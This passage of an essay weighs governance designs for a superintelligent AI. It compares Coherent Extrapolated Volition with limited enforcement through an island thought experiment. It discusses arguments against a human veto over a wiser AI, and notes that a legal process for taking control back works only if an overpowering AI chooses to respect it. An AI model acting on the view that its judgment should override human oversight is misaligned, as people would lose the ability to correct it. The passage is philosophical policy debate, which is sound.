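
Anyone can recount a vote, but if the AI announced that the islanders' wiser selves had rejected the ban on blasphemy, the ban's present supporters could not tell whether the prediction was right. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison assumes that the AI is wiser, which is what people would most need to know. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, and Carlsen has a long record of doing it, but ethics has no agreed measure of success.

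Bentham's Bulldog accepts that people should have good evidence before they hand over power. For example, they could survey professional philosophers about the AI's philosophical ability and see how well it ran a company. If the handover came early, there should also be a legal process for taking control back, like a constitutional convention. These conditions are sensible, but the legal process works only if an AI that nobody can overpower chooses to respect it.

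If there are no objective moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog would have the AI act as if moral theories had seats in a parliament, in proportion to how many people would hold each theory after reflection. A minority could then gain something by bargaining. On the island, the sect might accept the ban on invasion if the others gave up the ban on blasphemy. But the islanders could make this particular bargain themselves, without an AI predicting what anyone would think.

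### Critics who reject a hidden common goal

Leibo and colleagues object to an assumption they find behind CEV, that humanity has a common goal it has not yet discovered. On this assumption, moral disagreements come from misunderstanding, too little thought, or impulses that people's best selves would reject. They discuss a story in Yudkowsky's 2004 paper in which religious fundamentalists who are about to finish the first superintelligence imagine an atheist building it instead. Each side considers what it could say to stop the other from imposing its values, and both eventually agree not to impose their own. Leibo and colleagues think that some real disagreements would survive any amount of argument, and that societies hold together through laws, courts, legislatures and shared norms even though their members want different things.

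Their criticism is partly unfair, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave alone questions on which people's wishes conflict. But if deep agreement is rare, a CEV-based AI might study everyone in great detail and find little it could do.

Limited enforcement faces a version of the same problem. Leibo and his co-authors draw on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who doubted that a simple shared morality lies beneath each culture's detailed one. They point out that even preventing AI from killing everyone causes arguments, because some people would rather spend the money on caring for the sick. This example is weaker than they suggest, since somebody who would rather fund hospitals doesn't want AI to kill everyone. But disagreements about how much to give up for a shared goal do become important once an AI enforces a rule. All hundred islanders support the ban on pandemics, but they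 could still argue bitterly about how many laboratories the AI may search.

They also stress that every decision about a shared AI produces losers, and that a society has to keep the losers involved. The sect may tolerate losing the decision about invasion if it can argue its case again next year. But a ban on blasphemy could make it illegal for the sect to argue against the ban.

### Limited enforcement first, larger choices later

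People may be able to use one approach first and the other later. Dalrymple intends his design as a stopgap that would prevent catastrophes while researchers work on something more ambitious, perhaps in the style of CEV. The AI's main plan would run for a fixed number of decades, which its founders would choose by weighing the harm of temporary lock-in against the time the research might need.

Starting with limited enforcement and leaving extrapolation for later would postpone the most personal questions. At first, the AI would need information about laboratories and weapons but not about why each person holds their values. People could decide later whether to take part in an extrapolation, and whether to do so through interviews or something more intrusive. But if the AI kept everything it observed in the first stage, its successor could build models of people who never agreed to take part.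 To prevent this, the founders would have to require deletion from the beginning.

The first list would also have to leave people free to change their minds. Under a ban on invasion, people could still argue that some invasions are justified, but a ban on blasphemy might stop the sect from telling the fishers that they are wrong about storms. That would prevent the reflection on which the larger choices should depend.

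Waiting also has drawbacks. If the islanders would eventually ban factory farming, more pigs will suffer the longer they take to do it. Some people will also benefit from the first stage and try to prolong it. Bentham's Bulldog worries that attempts to keep decisions away from AI in the short term make people less likely ever to hand them over. If five powers had to consent to ending the first stage, and each had an independent 70% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five would agree would be only about 17%.

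A fixed end date removes the veto but could also end the protection before a replacement is ready. The founders could let the AI's other powers expire while the ban on pandemics continued until people voted to replace it. The AI would then keep checking laboratories and DNA orders after the deadline, and the founders would have to specify in advance what other monitoring must stop.
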